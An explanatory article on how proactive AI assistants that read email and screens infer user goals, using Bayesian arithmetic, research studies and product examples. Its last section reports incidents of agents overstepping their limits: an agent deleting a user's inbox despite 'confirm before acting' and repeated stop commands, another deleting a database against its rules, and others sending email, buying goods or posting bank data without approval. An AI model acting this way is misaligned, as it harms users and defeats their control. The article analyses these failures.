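# Uncertainty about user goals in proactive assistants that read email and screens

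## What does a proactive assistant see, and what must it guess?

A proactive assistant is software that offers or takes actions nobody asked for, based on what it observes. Most digital assistants have waited for a request, such as a typed question or an instruction to set an alarm, which contains most of the information they need about what the person wants. A proactive assistant must instead infer what the person would like done, if anything, from their email, their calendar and, in some products, their screen.

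A proactive assistant has to work out the user's *goal*, which is what the user wants to bring about now, including any limits on the means. The definition includes these limits because people often care about them as much as about the result. For example, someone may want a refund for a television but not want software writing to the shop in their name. The assistant's *evidence* is whatever it observes, such as emails, screenshots, clicks, calendar entries, and the user's earlier reactions. Occasionally the goal appears there in plain words, but more often the assistant has to guess it.

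### The products of late 2026

Proactive assistants reached ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, free for most uses and at first only in the US. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using only the accounts the user has given them access to.

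The companies' own examples are mostly household tasks. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request if the user approves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some American subscribers have also received unprompted texts from their Dot since 28 October. In Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse makes a grocery list, without being asked, from a recipe video the user saved on Instagram. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it.

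The third product, Instinct, comes from a startup. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports on its funding and on how it phones businesses for the user. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, Instinct takes in data including email, messages, calendars, audio, location and screen content, and its tasks include scheduling, inbox management and travel booking.

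According to Meta's announcement, whether Muse needs the user's approval depends on the kind of action. It needs consent to send an email or make a purchase, however obvious the user's wishes may be. The announcement gives no figure for how sure Muse must be of a goal before it suggests something. Sorting actions by kind is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether Muse has guessed the user's goal correctly.

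The idea of a proactive assistant is about thirty years older than these products. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described "interface agents" that watched how a person handled mail and meeting requests, then suggested what the person had done in similar situations. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip of 1997, brought unrequested help to a mass public and became notorious for interrupting people. LookOut, a 1999 Microsoft prototype, read email and offered to schedule meetings. OpenAI's nearest forerunner to Dots was Pulse, which Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) covered at its launch in September 2025. Pulse used email and calendar data to prepare daily suggestions, but took no larger steps by itself.

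### An email about Thursday

Maya has a budget review on Thursday. Her colleague Tom emails, "Could we do Friday instead?" Maya reads the message, opens Friday in her calendar, and goes back to the report she was writing without replying.

An assistant that reads Maya's mail and screen has seen all of this, and the evidence fits at least three goals. She may want the review moved and plan to answer Tom when the report is finished. She may want to keep Thursday and have looked at Friday only to have a reason ready. Or she may not have decided, and for now want nobody to settle the matter for her. The third possibility is easy to overlook because it doesn't match any task the software could complete.

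If Maya had typed "move the budget review to Friday at ten", a reactive assistant would have had to settle a few details, such as whether everyone is free. The proactive assistant first has to decide whether there is a task.

### From observation to reaction

The assistant works in a loop. It observes, infers a goal, chooses a response, carries it out, and reads the user's reaction, which becomes part of the evidence for the next round.

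An assistant can observe in response to an event or continuously. OpenAI's September release notes describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as new information in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. OpenAI's Computer History observes continuously, converting what a person does on a Mac into text files that later serve as context, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*. For business customers it is off by default, and each member has to opt in after an administrator enables it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. In Maya's case, the record might include Tom's message, the title of the report, and the fact that a calendar page for Friday was open for eleven seconds.

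Inference turns that record into a *belief*, the probabilities the assistant assigns to the user's possible goals. In current products, a large language model does the inference. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model.

Then comes the choice of a response. There are six, and Maya's assistant could use any of them:

- **Stay silent.** The assistant treats the matter as Maya's own and drops it.
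- **Keep watching.** It does nothing yet, but waits for more evidence, perhaps a reply to Tom.
- **Ask.** It puts a clarifying question, one whose answer separates the possible goals: "Do you want to move the review, or keep Thursday?"
- **Propose.** It describes a finished action and carries it out only if Maya accepts: "Everyone is free on Friday at ten. Shall I send the new invitation?"
- **Act reversibly.** It does something Maya can fully undo at small cost, such as placing a private hold on Friday at ten that only she can see.
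- **Act irreversibly.** It sends the new invitation to Tom and the others. Maya can move the meeting back, but she can't make four people forget the message, and one of them may already have given Thursday's slot to somebody else.

The list isn't a scale from timid to bold, because an action can interrupt the user less than a question does. Placing a private hold on Friday doesn't interrupt Maya in the middle of her report, but asking her a question does. An assistant can also combine responses. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. The Dot makes one inference (the user is hungry and won't stop to cook) and two proposals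 (the choice of deliveries and the prepared order). Its work before the first proposal is meant to change nothing, since OpenAI restricts unrequested background research to tools that can only read.

Carrying out the response involves checks that have little to do with the guess. In Muse, a separate program called the Sentinel must clear anything that reaches the internet. In Grok Bot, the equivalent product from Elon Musk's company xAI, Auto Review checks each action just before it happens. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, most actions then run on their own, while the rest wait behind a card showing the operation and its inputs, in some cases with a warning that the user can't undo it. Auto Review takes into account what the user has asked for in their own messages, but doesn't count text from an email as such a request. Under that rule, Tom's "Could we do Friday instead?" is evidence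 of what Tom wants but doesn't authorise any action on Maya's behalf.

The user's reaction gives the assistant feedback. On Grok Bot's cards the user can allow an action once, always allow it, or deny it, and these choices carry different amounts of information. "Always allow" can create a standing rule, while "allow once" settles one case. A refusal is ambiguous. Maya may reject the Friday proposal because she wants Thursday, because ten o'clock is too early, or because she'd rather write to Tom herself. Often the user doesn't respond. When work started without the user, xAI lets approval requests expire after about ten minutes, and an expired request may only mean that the user was at lunch. Companies still rely on this feedback. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, written when she ran OpenAI's applications business, Simo promised that Pulse would learn a user's goals and style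 from feedback over time.

In an ordinary chat, the user is waiting for the answer and will usually notice a bad one. When a proactive assistant sends an email the user didn't request, the user may not notice a mistake for days, which delays the feedback that would correct the assistant.

### Putting numbers on a guess

The probabilities in a belief are degrees of confidence, from zero for impossible to one for certain. If the assistant gives 0.6 to "Maya wants the review moved", the evidence supports that statement about as strongly as it would support the claim that a ball drawn blind from a bag of six red balls and four white ones is red. The 0.6 is not a frequency across many Thursdays, because the statement concerns only one. If the goals exclude each other and cover every case, their probabilities add up to one.

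Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells the assistant how to change these numbers when new evidence comes in:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies the probability each goal had before by how likely the new evidence would be if that were the goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after Tom's email, and before Maya does anything, the assistant gives 0.5 to "move", 0.3 to "keep Thursday" and 0.2 to "undecided". It then sees her open Friday's calendar and return to the report without replying. The calculation below uses illustrative figures for how likely that behaviour is under each goal.

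| Maya's goal | Before | Chance of this behaviour if so | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the review | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Keep Thursday | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Not decided | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. "Move" has risen to 0.60, but "undecided" has risen proportionally more. Maya's glance at Friday is strong evidence against "keep Thursday" but barely helps distinguish the other two goals, even though they call for quite different behaviour from the assistant.

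Bayes' rule keeps the assistant's probabilities consistent with one another, but their accuracy depends on the inputs. The usual test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true. An assistant is well calibrated at 0.6 if, across all the occasions when it gave a goal that probability, the user had the goal about 60 percent of the time. The test requires many such occasions and a way to find out afterwards what the user wanted, and a single person's inbox provides little of either.

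Calibration alone is also fairly easy to achieve, since an assistant can state the long-run average every time. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also reflects how well an assistant tells cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Suppose that in sixty of a hundred requests like Tom's, the user wants the meeting moved. An assistant that says 0.6 every time scores 0.24. One that says 0.9 every time scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 0.5 every time without knowing anything. A third assistant says 0.9 for half of the requests and 0.3 for the other half, and the user wants the meeting moved in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. It scores 0.15. The first and third assistants are both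 perfectly calibrated, but only the third would be much use to Maya, because it can tell which requests are more likely to mean the meeting should move.

A good belief still doesn't say what to do. For that the assistant needs some measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. *Expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. Let silence count as 0. Suppose that sending the new invitation outright is worth 10 if Maya wants the review moved, costs 20 if she wants to keep Thursday, and costs 10 if she hasn't decided. With the belief from the table, its expected utility is

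0.60 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 − 0.28 × 10 = 0.8

which is slightly better than silence. A proposal saves Maya a little less work, because she has to read it and click, so let it be worth 8 if she wants the move and cost 1 for the interruption otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.60 × 8 − 0.12 × 1 − 0.28 × 1 = 4.4. On these values the assistant should propose.

The values are also guesses, and Maya might choose quite different ones. But the arithmetic shows that an error in the belief lowers the value of sending the invitation more than the value of the proposal. If five percentage points of probability shift from "move" to "undecided", an error no user would notice in a single case, the value of sending the invitation drops from 0.8 to −0.2, which is worse than silence. The value of the proposal drops from 4.4 to 3.95.

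## Why do email and screen activity leave a user's goals uncertain?

The belief about Maya rested on illustrative figures for how likely her behaviour would be under each of the three goals. Those figures are assumptions about her habits, and her inbox doesn't contain them. Suppose Maya nearly always answers at once when she is happy to move a meeting. Then her silence is unlikely under "move", perhaps 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the same arithmetic gives 0.20 to "move", 0.24 to "keep Thursday" and 0.56 to "not decided". Changing this one assumption makes "move" the least likely goal instead of the most likely, even though the assistant has observed the same behaviour.

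There are several other sources of doubt, and only some of them shrink if the assistant watches for longer or connects to more accounts. An assistant that treats them all as a shortage of data may keep collecting data that doesn't help.

### One recording, several goals

Even a complete recording of somebody's screen can leave the goal open. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) used recordings of people carrying out written instructions on websites and Android phones, so they knew the true goal of each recording. Two people new to the material looked at a sample and wrote down what the user had been trying to do. Their descriptions matched the instruction for 80% of the web recordings and 76% of the phone recordings.

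Guesses about a user's goal can be wrong because the same actions can fit several goals. If a recording shows someone booking a sushi restaurant, the person may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or anywhere to eat in that part of town. The difference matters if the restaurant cancels. In another case, the instruction was "Turn WiFi on", but the WiFi was already on, so the recording showed someone opening the settings and changing nothing. This naturally suggested that the person wanted to see the settings.

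On the phone recordings, the two writers agreed with each other 94% of the time, far more often than they matched the user's actual goal. Most of their errors there were descriptions that were too general, and they tended to make the same errors. Agreement between observers, or between two models checking each other's work, is therefore weak evidence that they have identified the goal.

*Small Models, Big Results* (2025) suggests treating the 80% and 76% as a practical upper bound for this kind of task. That seems reasonable for a recording read on its own, but a proactive assistant may have years of a person's email, which the two writers lacked. It also has to guess from unfinished activity, such as Maya's eleven seconds on Friday's calendar page, whereas every recording in the study showed a completed task.

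Researchers who need to know users' true goals generally have to ask them. For *Act2Intention* (2026), by Yan, Ding and colleagues, a smartphone manufacturer logged 90 participants' phone activity for two months, including the open app, the screen, and each tap, swipe and typed text. The participants still had to write a short statement of what they intended when they switched apps, because the log didn't include it.

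### Why more watching may not settle it

Predicting behaviour from a known goal is the easy direction. The assistant faces the inverse problem, inferring the goal from the behaviour, and for that it needs an assumption about how the person acts on their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how much depends on this assumption. They divided a person into goals, R, and a "planner", p, which is whatever turns goals into actions, including the person's skills, biases and bad habits. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. The three are related by

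p(R) = π

The assistant observes part of the user's policy π, which is how they act in each situation, and must infer their goals R. It also doesn't know the planner, the process that turns R into π, so it has one equation with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any goals, some planner produces that policy from those goals. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner that produces π regardless of the goals is enough.

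Applied to Maya, the result allows some very odd accounts of her:

- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, including leaving Tom without an answer, and she is perfectly good at getting it.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and is perfectly bad at getting it.

All three accounts fit every email Maya has ever sent, though nobody would believe them about a colleague. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this rule fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The odd accounts are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account is longer, because it has to describe both what Maya values and how she procrastinates, forgets and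 gives in. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer can't help. For example, suppose Maya has received forty requests like Tom's and agreed to each after a day. She may be glad to move meetings but slow with her email, or she may dislike moving them but find it hard to refuse. If both explanations predict a late yes equally well, the odds between them are the same after forty cases as they were before the first.

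Other kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two accounts, such as a message in which Maya complains to a friend about her Fridays, or her answer to a direct question. But this works only if the assistant assumes that people mostly mean what they write. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because an assistant can't learn them from observation alone. People constantly make these assumptions about each other and often agree on them, which is how Maya's colleagues can guess fairly well what she wants. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that every guess depends partly on assumptions from outside the record, but not that assistants must fail.

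Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to infer goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose the best option available, or that they choose better options more often than worse ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which goals remain indistinguishable under the most common of these assumptions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. These are mathematical results about idealised learners and give no error rate for a real inbox, but they are a reason to distrust a confident guess about Maya's goals that depends on how promptly she answers email.

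### Off the screen and in other accounts

Tom may stop at Maya's desk and settle his request in a brief conversation. Her email and screen would not show that conversation, so an assistant that relied on them would still count the request as open.

Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, tested a system that turns what it observes into statements about the user, each with a confidence level. In one study, 18 participants gave it their last 200 emails. One said the emails in that account were "not representative of my life". Errors often arose from this kind of skew, with the system putting too much weight on one side of a person, such as their finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. In a second study, the system watched the screens of five people for five days. All five pointed out that it missed whatever happened away from the computer,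 and one wished it could also capture what they did on their phone.

Reading more email from the same account wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, because an inbox is an unrepresentative sample of a user's life. It contains receipts, newsletters and airline offers, but not a dinner conversation about whether to take a holiday. A thousand more receipts would make the assistant more confident in the same skewed picture. Connecting other accounts does help, but it exposes more private information, so users may reasonably refuse, which leaves gaps in the evidence.

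### The sender's wishes in the recipient's inbox

Other people write most of the messages in a user's inbox, usually because they want something. If Tom emails Maya asking to meet on Friday, his message is good evidence of what he wants but only indirect evidence of what she wants. An assistant that confuses the two can end up pursuing the sender's goals instead of Maya's.

After the system in the email study had read the 200 messages in order, participants judged a sample of its statements for accuracy and skipped any that violated their privacy. One participant, who had skipped three, explained that the system had drawn on a phishing email, a fraudulent message that poses as a genuine one. It had mistaken the subject of the fraud for the participant's own interest, with a "decently high confidence rating". The participant said the result was not "accurate at all".

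This is a single case, and the comment doesn't reveal what the email was about. But it is more worrying than a stray error for two reasons. Participants exported only their primary inbox, so Gmail had already filtered out some promotions and social notifications. The export also showed which messages the person had read and answered, so the system attributed the sender's words to the recipient despite having some evidence of how the recipient reacted to each email.

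A recipient's reaction to a message is usually better evidence of their goals than its arrival, which shows only that someone had their address. Even a reaction can mislead, because phishing emails are designed to get clicks. Companies' existing checks don't fully address the problem. For example, xAI's rule about email text prevents Tom's message from authorising an action, but the message can still change the assistant's belief about what Maya wants.

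### Limits nobody wrote down

People rarely tell a person or a machine all the limits on how they want something done, because those limits seem too obvious to mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) builds test scenarios from such omissions. A user who asks an assistant to "delete old documents to free up space" still wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. Someone who asks an assistant to forward a project's email thread to a new supplier expects it to remove the internal comments on pricing first. Someone who switches on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want to receive a call from an emergency contact.

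Several recent studies have measured how much people leave out of their requests to AI systems, and each counts something different:

| Study | Material | What people left out |
|---|---|---|
| Šekrst and Karlić | 2,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts | The requested action was only implied in 37.1% of task prompts in 2023 and 52.0% in 2025 |
| Wen and colleagues | 203 questions that researchers later rephrased | 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the first |
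| *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* | 500 real ChatGPT queries | A language model labelled more than 75% as underspecified |

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, attribute the rise to users who have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. Part of the rise comes from follow-ups such as "Try again", which depend on the earlier conversation, but the implied share also rose among opening prompts alone, from 32.4% to 44.6%. The people using ChatGPT also changed between those years, and the study can't separate the effect of different users from that of changed habits.

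Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers put to an AI research tool over two weeks. Of the cases with something missing, 45% lacked scope, such as the period or place the researcher had in mind, 37% lacked technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Because the study looked only at questions people had rephrased, its overall share of questions with something missing is bound to be high. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that selection but relies on a model's judgement of what counts as enough detail. Together, the three studies make it unlikely that complete requests are the norm, though none gives a rate that would apply to an inbox. All three also start from something the user typed, whereas a proactive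 assistant often has no request to work from.

An agent that doesn't know the user's limits may complete a task but break those limits along the way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and made versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits were vague or absent. It tested five models on these versions, each in four software set-ups. Unclear goals reduced task completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear limits reduced it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell by 73.0 points.

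The evaluators held agents to rules that the instructions no longer contained, so a large drop was expected. But users do the same when they judge an assistant by expectations they never voiced. The results also show that one gap is easier to notice than the other. An agent without a clear goal tends to get stuck, which the user will notice, while an agent without clear limits finishes the job, and the user may see no sign that anything is wrong. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Babysitting AI Agents*, when they asked 73 experienced users about agents that had handled tasks in unexpected ways. The users considered the failures they saw as more severe to be harder to notice.

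In Maya's case, the missing limit might be that she never moves a budget review without first telling her manager in person. An assistant could read every email she has sent without learning this.

### Evidence that has gone stale

An accurate observation can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. Participants in the five-day screen study received suggestions for things they had already done or were just finishing. The designers had foreseen part of this problem and gave each statement about the user its own rate of decay. "Is a Ph.D. student" stays useful for years, while "is debugging a memory leak" may be out of date within hours. However, these rates are themselves guesses by a language model.

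Long-term memory adds another difficulty because an assistant that stores facts will eventually store several versions of the same one. *StaleBench* (2026) uses the example of Peter Sagan, a cyclist who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. A typical memory system retrieves stored sentences that resemble the question, and both sentences resemble "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. On the benchmark's real facts, this search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Sorting the results by date is an easy improvement, but it can help only if a newer entry exists, and the assistant gets none when Tom settles the meeting at Maya's desk.

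Old preferences can be harder to override than old facts. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which assistants treated a remembered preference as the user's default goal. In one, a user asked for material on the theory of Indian classical music, and the assistant found some but tied it to an earlier interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. The answer looked mostly right, which makes this sort of error easy to miss.

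Goals also change within a single sitting, so an assistant that correctly infers the original goal can be wrong by the end. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents, and used a language model to sort the users by behaviour. Users who redirected the goal partway through accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8.0% of the others. These figures suggest that such changes are uncommon but not rare, though they may not hold for office workers, because the programmers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions.

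### When there is no settled preference

Maya may not have decided about Friday. In that case there is nothing definite for the assistant to discover, however good its evidence.

Some preferences form only when a person sees the options. *AcCoRD* (2026) gives the example of someone shopping for running shoes who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates. Asking at the outset whether they want one would be pointless, but they start to want one after the assistant mentions a shoe that has it. The benchmark's shoppers are language models following a script, so the example doesn't show how common this is among people. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) points out that users may even begin with no direction and build their intentions during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. This makes users' reactions harder to interpret. If the assistant shows Maya a finished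 invitation for Friday at ten and she accepts, her click may reflect a wish she already had or one that the proposal created.

*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, October 2026) separates uncertainty caused by missing data (epistemic), which more observation can reduce, from real variability in what the user prefers (aleatoric), which it can't. A single probability doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose Maya has agreed to one of two requests to move a meeting, while her colleague Priya has agreed to 100 of 200 with no visible pattern. Both have an acceptance rate of 0.5. If each agrees to one more request, Maya's rate rises to 0.67 and Priya's to 0.502. The assistant still has a lot to learn about Maya, but it may have learned that Priya has no fixed preference, in which case more questions would only annoy her.

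Whether uncertainty about a user's goals is irreducible depends on what the assistant can see. Priya's answers may follow entirely from whose turn it is to collect the children, which never appears in her work calendar. Without that information, her answers would still look arbitrary to the assistant after another 200 requests. With access to the family calendar, it could learn the pattern from more data.

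An and colleagues also distinguish predictions based on a user's own behaviour from those based on other people's. An assistant may expect Maya to agree because she has agreed before in similar circumstances, or because most people do. The probability could be the same, but in the second case the assistant has learned very little about Maya. Their own example is a home assistant that adjusts the lights automatically after seeing the user's preference repeatedly in the same situation, but only suggests the change when the situation is new. Their position paper draws on fields such as the prediction of pedestrians' movements and includes no experiment. It leaves open whether an assistant could make these distinctions reliably from email and screenshots.

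New assistants have to rely on other people's patterns because they start with no history of the user. The system in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first learns shared patterns of preference from users simulated by a language model, then adapts to one person through their feedback. Until that feedback builds up, its predictions about Maya are based on the simulated users.

Language models can fill in some of what a user leaves unsaid by drawing on general patterns learned from other people. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left plausible requirements out of the instructions they gave to models from 2024 and early 2025. The models still met 41.1% of the missing requirements almost every time. They did best on format, where most users want much the same thing. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning in travel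 advice, the figure fell to 22.9%. Newer models may well do better. But a personal exception, such as "Maya doesn't mind moving meetings, except budget reviews", is also conditional, and it is harder to infer than a weather warning because patterns from other people give the assistant no reason to expect it.

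## How does a wrong guess become an unwanted action?

An assistant that doesn't know about Maya's exception for budget reviews will sometimes guess wrong about them. A wrong guess does her no harm until the assistant acts on it. Unwanted actions also happen when the guess was right, and when the assistant didn't need to guess because the user had given a clear instruction. News reports often describe all three cases as an agent "going rogue", although they need different remedies.

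### Six routes to an unwanted action

One way to tell the routes apart is to ask whether the unwanted action would still have happened if the assistant's belief about the user's goal had been well calibrated. If so, the fault lies outside the assistant's handling of uncertainty.

| Route | What happens to Maya | Would a well-calibrated belief have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The assistant moves the review, but she wanted to keep Thursday | Usually, because the assistant would have had enough doubt to hold back |
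| Missing limit | It moves the review, as she wanted, before she has told her manager | Only if the belief covers her limits as well as the result she wants |
| Wrong time or person | It sends the right invitation after Tom has withdrawn his request, or to the wrong Tom | Sometimes: doubt helps with stale evidence, but not with a misdirected message |
| Suggestion treated as permission | She asks which times are free, and it books one | Not by itself, because the assistant can be right about her goal and still lack permission |
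| Lost instruction | She wrote "check with me first", but the assistant no longer has that text | No, because she had already settled the matter |
| Execution error | It intends to book Friday at ten and books Saturday | No |

The fourth route deserves a closer look, because a simple calculation of expected utility can recommend it. Suppose Maya has asked for a suggested time, and the assistant now gives 0.95 to "move", 0.02 to "keep Thursday" and 0.03 to "not decided". With the same values as before, sending the invitation outright is worth

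0.95 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 − 0.03 × 10 = 8.8

and proposing it is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 1 = 7.55. So the assistant should send it, even though Maya asked only for a suggestion. There is nothing wrong with the belief. The calculation leaves out what it costs Maya when software takes a decision she had kept for herself. If that costs her 5 whether or not the guess is right, the value of sending drops to 3.8 and the proposal wins again. An assistant that is nearly certain of the goal therefore still needs some account of what it may do about it.

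Real incidents rarely fit a single route, and public accounts of them usually come from the person affected, who can't see inside the software. The classifications below are the most plausible readings of those accounts.

### Misjudging what the user wants

Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* best illustrates the first route, with a harmless case. A woman named Choi asked her assistant, TARS, to watch her company's revenue from AI courses and flag anything noteworthy. A firm then bought courses in an unusual but legitimate pattern. From the payments alone, the purchases looked exactly like duplicate charges, so TARS flagged them, recommended refunds, and prepared to reverse thousands of dollars of real revenue.

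TARS was wrong about the payments, and therefore about what Choi would want done. She had given it read-only access, so nothing had to be undone. Choi said that with write access, it would have issued a refund the client hadn't asked for. A better-calibrated assistant would have given some weight to the possibility that one firm was buying many courses, and would have asked about the purchases before preparing refunds.

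Olejnik, who writes about security, gave a first-hand account of an agent that was missing a limit. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and connect it to their accounts. Its job was to publish assessments on a website, ClawdINT. It found relevant analytical material, credited the source correctly, and published a well-structured assessment. But the material was internal, and someone from the vendor asked Olejnik to take the assessment down. He did so immediately, but some people may already have read it.

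The agent had access to the material and a task that involved publishing, and it apparently treated these as sufficient reason to publish the material. Olejnik's explanation is that an agent connected to several systems will combine what it finds in all of them, and may not distinguish internal material from publishable material unless somebody explicitly restricts it. Doubt about what it was allowed to publish would have helped, even if the agent was completely sure that its user wanted a good assessment on the site.

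The email that Instinct sent in August 2026 probably belongs to the same group. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, had connected her email to the assistant while trying it. She wrote in a public post that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first" (reproduced in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved*, 2026). She couldn't unsend the message, so she disconnected her email.

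If the email was as innocuous as Stanton described, Instinct may have correctly guessed what she would have written. But it missed that she wanted to see messages before they went out in her name. Her mailbox was no more likely to reveal this than Maya's is to reveal her rule about telling her manager first. Stanton also described a harm that doesn't depend on what the email said: "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

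### Taking a request for advice as permission

Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* summarises a March 2026 report by The Verge about an incident inside Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its analysis publicly as a reply without approval, though only the engineer was supposed to see it. The advice was wrong, and an employee acted on it, which briefly exposed sensitive data.

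The engineer had asked for an analysis and the agent had seen an unanswered question, so answering it was the natural next step. A colleague might have done the same, but would usually have known whether the engineer wanted to check the answer first. Somebody could delete the reply afterwards, and the exposure did end, but that wouldn't undo the exposure that had already happened.

This incident combines at least two routes, because the answer went to the wrong audience and was also incorrect. The incorrect advice did the damage, but it would have been less likely to cause harm if it had gone only to the engineer who asked for it, who might have noticed the mistake.

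*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from 2025 in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card instead of listing the options. People who look for cheap eggs often want to buy some, so the inference about his goal was reasonable, but he hadn't given Operator the decision to buy.

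### When the instruction disappears

Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026, she told an OpenClaw agent with access to her inbox to "confirm before acting", according to her post, which ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reprints in part. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Wang and colleagues record that she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported from Yue's post that the agent deleted the entire inbox and that she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

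Yue's instruction clearly required confirmation, so following it would have protected the emails she wanted to keep, even if the agent was very unsure which ones they were.

The likely cause is the limit on how much text a language model can take into account at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, many agents replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may include the task but leave out a condition attached to it. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent then kept working from an incomplete record of what she had told it, with no sign that anything was missing.

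Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days, so a user can often recover them. But restoring thousands of messages also brings back those the user wanted deleted. A user who notices the mistake after 30 days may not be able to recover anything.

An agent can also break an instruction it still has. In another case ICAEW describes, an agent working for the car-rental software company PocketOS deleted a company database in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, it quoted the rule against destructive commands that it had just broken, so the rule was available to it, at least afterwards. The two failures would have looked much the same to the founder and Yue, but storing an instruction outside the context window would address only the failure in Yue's case.

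### A bank statement on Slack and 72 eggs

In early October 2026, Grok Bot posted the bank balances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, in a Slack channel that his company's executives use. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) bases its account on Mac's posts and his screenshots of the conversation. Mac had connected the bot to his bank account. The bot prepared a "monthly financial audit" with detailed expenses, including drains for a septic tank and payments on his credit cards, and published it under his name. When Mac complained, the bot apologised and said it would delete the post if it was still up, but colleagues who had read it would still know what it said.

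The audit itself may have been fine, but it went to the wrong place, and it's hard to believe that any reasonable estimate of Mac's wishes would have favoured the executives' channel. Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer. If that was the cause, the problem was mainly a failure to keep his personal data separate from his work, and a more careful estimate of his goals would have done little to prevent it. A check on the destination might have caught it, since sending a personal bank balance to a work channel is suspicious whatever the user's goals are.

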